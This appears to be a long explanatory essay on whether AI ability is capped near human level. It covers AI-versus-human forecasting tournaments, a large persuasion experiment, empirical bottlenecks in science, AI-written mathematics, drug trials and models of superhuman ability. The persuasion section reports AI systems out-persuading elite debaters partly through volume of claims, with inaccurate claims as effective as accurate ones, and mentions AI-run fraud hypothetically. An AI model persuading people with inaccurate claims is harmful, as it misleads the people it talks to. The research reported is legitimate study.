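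Alexander disagrees, though only with about 70% confidence. He points out that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, because few people would watch if they knew the winner. The football model used home advantage and each team's record of wins and losses. Adding the record to a model based only on home advantage improved predictions by a certain amount, and the markets then improved them by about half as much again. Since the record shows how good the teams are, a gain half that size doesn't sound negligible. The film model already included the number of screens showing each film and the number of people searching for it online, which made it easy to distinguish a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

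Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams and found that the best market was still only slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 13.0 points compared with 13.5 for the win–loss model. Alexander isn't persuaded, because forecasters do much better on geopolitics. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat always guessing 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by about 0.04.

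That comparison shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football, but not how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be. Some geopolitical questions are very easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and anyone who answers 1% gains almost the full 0.25 points over always answering 50%. Easy questions increase the professionals' lead over guessing but leave a better forecaster almost no room to improve on the professionals.

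Alexander then estimates how high the best possible AI could score on a scale loosely based on Metaculus results. Guessing 50% on everything scores about −20, an average person 0, the combined forecast of a crowd 25, professionals 35 and perfection 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. Alexander makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, by assuming that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance.

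| Earlier advance | Best possible score | Average probability given to events that happen, when a market says 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From human to computer chess | 85 | 62% |

Small figures in the last column can represent large disagreements with the market. Suppose a forecaster can sort events that the market puts at 50% into two equal groups, one in which 64% of the events happen and one in which 36% do. The forecaster's average probability for the events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. But a bet at even odds on an event with a 64% chance earns an average profit of 28% of the stake. Even Alexander's lowest anchor could be very profitable for a trader, at least until other traders had the same system.

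Alexander acknowledges that the anchors are uncertain. He did some of the rough arithmetic with help from AI systems. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal improvements. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and one reviewer suggested 40 for messier real conditions.

This last doubt matters because the second anchor and the chess anchor both depend on Samotsvety's lead over the professionals. If Samotsvety scores 50, it leads by 15 points, and adding another 15 gives the second anchor of 65. If it scores 40, the lead is 5 points and the second anchor falls to 45. The chess anchor triples the lead, so with the lower score it would add 15 points instead of 45. It also relies on the unsourced figure of 2.4 pawns. Alexander himself treats the anchors as illustrations of what ordinary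 progress would look like if it continued, and none of them is evidence that the limit is where he puts it.

### AI systems against human forecasters

AI forecasters now compete with people on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have been in the AI's training data. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of every AI model. It projected that AI would pass the website's wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

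Specialised systems, which combine general-purpose language models with software that plans research, gathers data and compares several answers, improved faster than that might suggest. Scott Alexander estimated on his blog Astral Codex Ten that in July 2026 the best of them would score about 31 on the Metaculus scale, compared with 36 for the professionals. That month the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here meant "statistically indistinguishable". The two could be equally skilled, or there could be a modest difference that the test had too few questions to detect.

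The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament with about fifty questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. During the summer tournament, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win it. An AI won for the first time on 5 September. According to the Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI systems had taken the top two places.

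A tournament this short depends heavily on luck, as the earlier example with fifty questions showed. Partway through the summer, a Preseen system that had done well in spring was in 40th place. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Hundreds of entrants took part, and how surprising three AI systems in the top five would be also depends on how many of the entrants were AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

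Some AI forecasters have also made a lot of money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how a typical system would perform. Alexander asked and learned that the feat wasn't repeatable, since the AI had already taken the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for them. He thinks much of the advantage came from speed and diligence, because an AI system can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets each week.

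*Tetlock Among the Machines* makes a similar point about accuracy. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take its author a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Such a system can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis, while a human has to rely on judgement to save time. The author also lists weaknesses that seem fixable, such as web pages the systems can't open, and takes these as a sign that the systems are not close to their ceiling.

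These results don't refute the prediction about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and particularly not teams with simple tools. Parity is not outperformance, the Cup ranks individual entrants on many subjects besides geopolitics, and neither comparison tested AI against a well-organised team. (The "simple automated tools" presumably don't include AI forecasters.)

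The results don't confirm the prediction either, because AI would reach parity with the professionals whether it was about to level off or keep rising. Alexander calls the question "a great test case" for this reason. He estimates that AI systems have been gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best system would score about 42 by July 2027, clearly above the professionals. If the best score is still near 36 by then, the claim that humans are close to the limit will look much stronger. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

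Even if AI systems clearly beat humans on traditional questions, they might not do so on every useful kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after the September result, says that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But a government often wants a conditional forecast, such as how crime would change if it cut spending on police. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Scott Alexander, the blog's author, thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

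### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. They weren't told which they were chatting with. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

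The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had 21 days' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The most persuasive people in each expert group could win up to £1,000. A later experiment included professional fundraisers, whose median career total was about 10,000 conversations.

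| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(Changes are relative to the comparison group. The last row measures AI's lead within the coaching experiment alone, and the others use results from several experiments.)

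The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

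The AI beat champions by too wide a margin for people to be near the limit of persuasion in these conversations. It didn't need subtler arguments to do this. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters.

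The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the persuasive effect rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added 4.2 points. If each tripling adds the same amount, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. People might stop reading long before that, and agreement can't exceed 100. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed fairly little and 3.7 among those who already agreed more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead may be smaller in the second group partly because those people had less room to change.

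The same group had earlier found diminishing returns to model size. In one study, 24 models wrote single political messages, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. In a later study of conversations, training with ten times as much computing power made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by over 3 points, about as much as the fitted line implies for a hundredfold increase in computing power. As with long tasks, developers could gain more by changing how they trained and instructed a model than by making it larger.

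When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would produce a larger lasting effect.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the professionals raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

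This doesn't meet the terms of the 2025 prediction either. Narayanan and Kapoor specified persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and they had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, and £1 is very little money. The professionals also worked alone and could not paste in prepared answers, so the experiments didn't test a human team with simple tools.

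The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks need fast calculation or reactions. But in text-based persuasion, speed accounted for most or all of the machine's advantage. They could count slow typing among the minor human weaknesses they wanted to allow for, but a campaign choosing between hiring people and running an AI system has no reason to do the same.

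In a fair test of the exact prediction, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something that clearly harmed them, and ethics committees are unlikely to approve a test with serious losses. Criminals already persuade people to hand over their savings, so the best evidence may eventually come from comparing frauds run by AI systems with frauds run by people. Because an AI system can contact far more potential victims than a human can, investigators would have to determine whether any greater success came from more persuasive conversations or from more attempts.

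## What can be inferred without new observations

Settling the disputes about forecasting and persuasion required new evidence from completed tournaments and from conversations with thousands of people. In the 2023 exchange, the sceptic thought most of science depended on new evidence in the same way. An empirical bottleneck is a point where progress requires new observations or experiments that more thinking cannot replace. If such bottlenecks are common, an AI system far cleverer than any scientist would still spend much of its time waiting for results.

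### Many theories that fit the same data

The sceptic's main example was molecular nanotechnology, or building machines atom by atom. The sceptic thought that many sets of physical laws fit everything anyone has observed, and that even a computer of unlimited power could not tell which set is correct from those observations alone. A gear made of a few thousand atoms might turn under some of these laws and fall apart under others, so the computer could not design the gear.

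Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, explains why computing power can't solve it. For two theories *A* and *B* and data *D*:

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)]

The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the probability of the data under *A* divided by its probability under *B*. If those probabilities are equal, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A reasoner can still prefer the theory that seemed more natural at the start, but that preference may be wrong.

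Existing observations may not be enough to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers found Neptune within a degree of where he told them to look. In 1859 he reported an oddity in Mercury's orbit and again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Mercury's orbit looked odd because Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong. Le Verrier had reasoned in much the same way both times, and he couldn't have known from the orbits alone that only his first explanation was right.

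Still, the sceptic's conclusion about nanotechnology is too strong. Rival theories matter to an engineer only if they make different predictions about the machine. If they all predict that a gear will turn, the engineer doesn't need to know which is true. If only some do, building the gear will rule out the theories that predicted the wrong result. Existing quantum theory also predicts the behaviour of atoms in ordinary conditions very accurately wherever the calculation can be completed. The sceptic's computer could complete any calculation, so the laws it couldn't choose between might differ only about conditions in which no gear will ever operate, such as the inside of a black hole.

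The argument is stronger for a system with a large but limited computer. Such a system would have to approximate the behaviour of thousands of interacting atoms, and it might have to build things to test its approximations. The respondent thought the limit on inference from data was far above human level but left the question of nanotechnology open.

### An alien message and a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for such a high limit in May 2008 with a short story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that delivers one bit per second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, when people have received 4,194,304 bits, arranged in a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. A new grid then arrives every ten years. The grids turn out to be frames of a film from a world with different physics,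 and by the fifth frame people can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that what can be inferred from data has a theoretical limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he writes that people who learn that a quantity is bounded tend to assume the bound is a familiar size.

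A simple count of bits seems to support him. A webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. A program that simulates general relativity might take 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits. If every bit in the picture halved the possibilities, less than 1% of one frame would pick out that program from all others of the same length.

Pure thought achieves less in the story than its moral suggests. After years of work on the first grid, two theories remain, one about objects in a five-dimensional space and one about cells that change according to fixed rules. Nobody can choose between them until the second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits rule out the theory about cells. The third grid then forces a major revision of the surviving theory. Before the humans build anything in the aliens' world, they read some of the aliens' physics papers and send instructions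 to laboratories there.

An artist composed a simulated alien message, which a European spacecraft transmitted from Mars. A father and daughter decoded it after about a year, but people still debate what it means, according to Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars*. Solvers can find a message's structure by studying it long enough, but its meaning may depend on facts that the message doesn't contain.

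In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim about the apple in detail. Titotal argues that the number of bits in a picture is a poor measure of how much it reveals. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on reveals hardly more than a toy camera would. Successive frames of a falling apple also repeat much of the same information, so although the first few reveal a great deal, the two-thousandth adds almost nothing.

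Webcam footage contains none of the information that would matter most. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. The force between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of this distance because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg and an apparatus sealed against draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798.

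Anyone who watched two apples fall side by side would see them accelerate downwards together, with no sign that they attracted each other. To explain this by Newton's theory, the viewer would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple lay out of sight below. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. According to general relativity, no experiment in a small enough room could distinguish that spaceship from a planet. Even testing whether the acceleration is constant would take at least four frames rather than three, because any three heights at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly.

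A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that the light holds clues instead, since Einstein's path to relativity began with puzzles about light. titotal doubts that a webcam would record enough, because it reduces each point to amounts of red, green and blue, and the viewer has no independent way to know the light source's temperature. At the end, titotal reveals that the pictures of an apple and grass illustrating the argument were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. A viewer who became confident of general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

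Whether titotal refutes Yudkowsky's claim depends on what the claim meant. titotal takes it to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, and the calculations make that very hard to believe. But Yudkowsky wrote only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory. A reasoner that works through every short program will eventually reach general relativity without ever seeing an apple. On that reading the claim may be true, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to use the theory to build something.

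Yudkowsky gives a better example in *Einstein's Speed*. He imagines a world in which physicists add one correction after another to Newton's theory, combine them into general relativity, and then insist that nobody could have guessed it from Mercury's orbit alone. In reality, Einstein completed the theory in 1915, four years before astronomers confirmed that the Sun bends starlight. A good theorist evidently needs much less data than a clumsy method would. But Einstein also started with a theory of electricity and magnetism based on decades of laboratory work, and with precise measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate.

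The two writers disagree less than it seems. titotal thinks an AI system could have discovered the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, and acknowledges that no real system would have to work from two pictures. Any AI system built today can read the results of millions of experiments. The practical question is how much more can be inferred from those results, and the examples of the alien film and the apple don't settle it.

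### What a better experimenter can save

A simple calculation shows how far skill can reduce the need for experiments. Suppose a scientist has 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and can test them only with experiments that have yes-or-no results.

A scientist who tests the hypotheses one at a time will need about 512 experiments on average. A better scientist designs each experiment to show which half of the remaining list contains the truth. The first experiment leaves 512 hypotheses, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves only one, so this scientist needs about one-fiftieth as many experiments.

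No one can average fewer than ten experiments because, as in sorting by comparison, ten answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. A lucky scientist might test the right hypothesis first, but any plan that allows for such luck needs more than ten experiments in other cases. Once the scientist halves the list every time, more intelligence can't reduce the average number of experiments.

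Like other proved limits, this one depends on its rules:

- An experiment with 32 distinguishable results, instead of two, would let the scientist finish in two experiments, because 32 × 32 = 1,024.
- Old data may make some hypotheses likelier than others. If one has a 50% chance of being true and the rest share the remainder, the scientist can test the favourite first and will need only about six experiments on average.
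- Errors raise the number. If each answer has an 11% chance of being wrong, it carries half as much information, as with Shannon's noisy channel, so the scientist needs at least about 20 experiments to be nearly certain.

Running more experiments need not take more time. The scientist can number the hypotheses in binary, using ten digits, and design each experiment to test whether a different digit of the true hypothesis's number is 1. No experiment depends on another's result, so all ten can run at once. If each takes a year, the scientist has the answer in one year instead of ten. A rich but unskilled scientist could get it just as soon by running 1,023 separate tests at the same time.

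In real science, there may be no experiment that divides the list in half. A doctor can't give a patient 512 drugs at once to find out whether one of them works. Scientists also don't start with a complete list that is certain to include the truth. Le Verrier's list for Mercury contained arrangements of unseen matter, and testing them perfectly would only have shown him that they were all wrong. Thinking of a new kind of hypothesis is a separate skill, which the calculation doesn't limit.

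### Ideas that a computer can check

The number of experiments matters little when each one takes almost no time or money. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges become good at their work, but parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often do little better than novices. The first group faces similar tasks repeatedly and soon learns whether its judgments were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. The comparison suggests that an AI system could improve fastest by practising tasks that recur and give quick feedback.

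Programmers can check whether code is faster by running it, so the respondent thought more computing power would remove the bottleneck there. Mathematics also needs no observations of the world, but checking can still be a bottleneck. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely written, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

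Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have such proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but either way, human experts would have to check a large part of the work.

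The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

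A referee who needed one week per manuscript would take about 14 years to review 722 manuscripts, and one week may be optimistic. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found only seven that seemed relevant to him. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, which collects unsolved problems as a test for AI, avoids this difficulty by choosing problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI describes evaluating ordinary mathematical papers as laborious and error-prone even for people.

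More computation can remove much of this delay, so it isn't an empirical bottleneck in the strict sense. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with a Lean proof of each. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in all, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it claimed to have solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and reported taking 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Mathematicians don't have to check every line of a formally verified proof for errors, but they must still judge whether the formal statement captures the original question and whether the result matters.

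Protein structure is a more surprising case because proteins are physical objects, and biologists used to have to measure their structures one by one. A single structure could take months or years of laboratory work. By 2020, a public archive started in 1971 held about 170,000 structures. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this archive and on the genetic sequences of many more proteins. The sequences contain indirect evidence about shape because, when two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing related species therefore reveals which parts lie close together.

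AlphaFold could then predict many structures that nobody had measured, often about as accurately as an experiment. Existing data already contained the necessary information, but people had been unable to extract it. This is much better evidence for the respondent's high limit than the falling apple, though AlphaFold depended on half a century of experiments. It also doesn't contradict the sceptic, who distrusted most biological data but made an exception for gene sequences because machines had collected them.

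In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory measurements and found that many matched very closely, but that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, extended the method to combinations of proteins with drugs, DNA and RNA. It was less accurate on RNA than the best human-assisted method. One likely reason is that biologists had measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures for it to learn from.

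### Ideas that have to wait for people

Knowing the shape of a protein doesn't tell a doctor whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the outside world limits the speed of this kind of progress. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle, in which a better system collects better data and the data improves the system, but they needed more than two decades because they had to collect much of the data on real roads. Mistakes there can kill, so they could expand each round only cautiously.

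Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. They see "hard limits" on the speed of gaining new knowledge about people, from the effects of drugs to the effects of economic policies, because experiments have social costs. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow AI developers to expand such experiments rapidly.

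The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some in ten or twenty hours. Any fundamental limit on how fast someone can learn to drive must allow learning at least that fast. Current AI systems need more experience because they learn less from each example, but the project sees no reason why this should remain true. It therefore treats data efficiency as a quantity to estimate in a forecast rather than a fixed speed limit.

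This is a good answer about learning, although a teenager also brings more than fifteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. It is a weaker answer about proving that self-driving cars are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the cars caused no deaths, they would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that.

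The cars would have to drive the same test distance however quickly they had learned. If each car drove 200 miles a day, a fleet of 100 would take about 38 years to cover it, and a fleet of 10,000 would take less than five months. The delay therefore depends largely on how many unproven cars a society will accept on its roads, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a social cost. Engineers could shorten the test by counting minor crashes, which are far more common, but only if they knew that these reliably predicted deaths.

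Drug trials have a similar structure, except that a more capable designer can make the trial smaller. Suppose that 10% of patients with some disease die within a year. The table gives the approximate number of patients a trial needs to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's benefit at the usual 5% significance level, if half of them receive the drug.

| Deaths with the drug | Patients needed |
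| --- | --- |
| 9% | 27,000 |
| 8% | 6,400 |
| 5% | 860 |
| 2% | 270 |

A trial of a drug that prevents eight deaths in a hundred needs only a hundredth as many patients as a trial of a drug that prevents one, but both trials must follow each patient for a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used this kind of reasoning in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in about nine months because the benefit was so clear. More broadly, he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and the same land, we could ask how much more progress additional intelligence would bring, and what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful.

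Amodei's list of such factors included the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals, for example, grow at their own pace. Missing data holds back particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He thought superintelligence might help them mainly by getting a larger particle accelerator built sooner. Amodei expected these obstacles to matter most at first. He argued that AI systems would eventually find ways around many of them, for example by designing better laboratory methods, though some would never disappear.

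Amodei also thought that biology was often short of ideas rather than data. Researchers had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR, but took roughly another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He guessed that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, about ten times the normal speed. He based this on judgement and examples, without measuring how much each obstacle slows research, and his company sells AI.

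About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If an AI system could always pick the one that would succeed, companies would need about a tenth as many trial programmes for each approved drug. As with the 1,024 hypotheses, greater intelligence could not reduce the number further, because companies must still test the drug that succeeds. The remaining trials would not necessarily be shorter, although drugs with stronger effects and better early signs of success could shorten them.

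On social policy, the AI Futures Project suggested in a 2025 reply that a system that learned efficiently might discover a good deal about society from the several hundred million conversations people were already having with ChatGPT every day. Companies can also run some experiments on people cheaply, such as showing different messages to different users. But records of what people say and do are often not enough to determine causes. If families who choose a certain kind of school also have higher incomes, researchers can't tell from their conversations how much of their children's success is due to the school.

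Researchers can sometimes find an accidental experiment in old records, such as a school that chose its pupils by lottery, and an AI system might find many more. If the records contain no such experiment, they have to begin a new study and wait. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave preschool places to some of 123 poor children and later compared them with the rest. They reported on the children's earnings and arrests at age 40, more than 35 years after the experiment began. An AI system studying how a new kind of preschool affects children's lives at age 40 would have to wait about as long, unless it could find something measurable at age six that reliably predicted the result.

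## From limits on single tasks to the width of the superhuman range

A limit on sorting, forecasting or drug trials applies to one kind of task. The sceptic in the 2023 exchange had to generalise from many such limits to conclude that AI's overall ability will stay close to human level. The respondent disputed that generalisation, and whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what "close" means.

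### Three ways to measure the width

The upper end of the mildly superhuman range, where systems overwhelmingly surpass the best humans, is vague. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will pass various milestones, defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Two people could accept that definition and still disagree about how large a margin counts as "much better".

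Suppose they agree on a distance along some scale of ability. They can then ask how much computing power a developer would need to cover it, and how long that would take. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of ability, then

years to cross = width in ability / (ability gained per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year)

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess for each quantity. It measures ability in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in one profession differ. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the middle. It measures resources in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

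The essay guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations. A system that started slightly below the best humans and received a millionfold increase would gain 7.2 standard deviations and finish about six above them, a bigger lead than the best person in the profession has over the median one. The millionfold increase would take five years at the recent rate of about 1.2 tenfold increases a year. The essay's median guess is that it would take one year once AI systems did all the research at an AI company.

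The table shows how long the same gain of 7.2 standard deviations would take if the guess about returns were wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Effective compute needed | Time at the recent rate | Time at a millionfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | A trillion times as much | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1.2 | A million times as much | 5 years | 1 year |
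| 2.4 | A thousand times as much | 2½ years | 6 months |

The range is equally wide in ability in every row, but the resources and time needed to cross it vary greatly. These figures also assume the logarithmic returns that the sceptic proposes, so diminishing returns are compatible with crossing the range in a few months. Redwood Research calls the essay speculative and puts "huge error bars" on the figure of 1.2.

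A report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gives a similar contrast for a range that ends at human level. Its best guess was that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20% of them. But in its simulation, which allowed for rising investment, developers typically took three years to achieve that increase.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, predicts that AI will move through the range above human level more slowly, over years if not decades. It argues that AI researchers often have to wait for hardware and training runs, so a cleverer researcher can't speed up everything, and that further gains in intelligence may require more and more resources.

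### The reply step by step

The respondent never set out the reply formally. It can be put like this:

1. A bounded task has a best possible score.
2. An agent slightly better than the best humans may come close to that score.
3. A vastly better agent can't exceed it either.
4. So the two agents will get nearly the same score.
5. A score near the limit therefore can't tell us which of the two agents earned it.

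A bright ten-year-old and a professor of mathematics may both get full marks on a multiplication test, but nobody would infer that the professor knows hardly any more mathematics than the child. Similarly, the sceptic imagined one system writing code that runs 10% faster than the best human code, and an infinitely powerful one reaching 11%. The small gap on this task doesn't show how the two systems would compare on others.

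The reply removes a piece of evidence for the sceptic's conclusion without supporting the opposite one. The sceptic could answer that the professor's extra knowledge is useless if every problem worth solving resembles a multiplication table. We need to know how many tasks are too hard for people but possible for something more capable, and how much those tasks matter.

### A model with easy and hard tasks

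A small model makes this exact. Give each agent an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and let the chance of success be

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

This is the logistic function, whose graph is an S-shaped curve. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

If the best humans have ability 0 and two systems have abilities 6 and 12, even the weaker system has an overwhelming lead. It fails about once in 400 attempts at tasks that the best humans complete half the time, and they succeed about once in 400 attempts at tasks that it completes half the time.

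If both systems take a test of 100 questions of difficulty 0, the system at 6 has a 78% chance of a perfect score and the system at 12 has a 99.9% chance. If we didn't know which system had taken the test, a perfect score would multiply the odds in favour of the stronger one by only 1.28. A question of difficulty 9 would distinguish them far better, because the system at 6 has a 5% chance of answering it correctly and the system at 12 has a 95% chance. One correct answer to this question would be as informative as about 1,200 consecutive correct answers to the easy ones.

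We can see the overall effect of greater ability by averaging the chance of success over a set of tasks. The table shows this average for four sets.

| Tasks | Humans (0) | System at 6 | System at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
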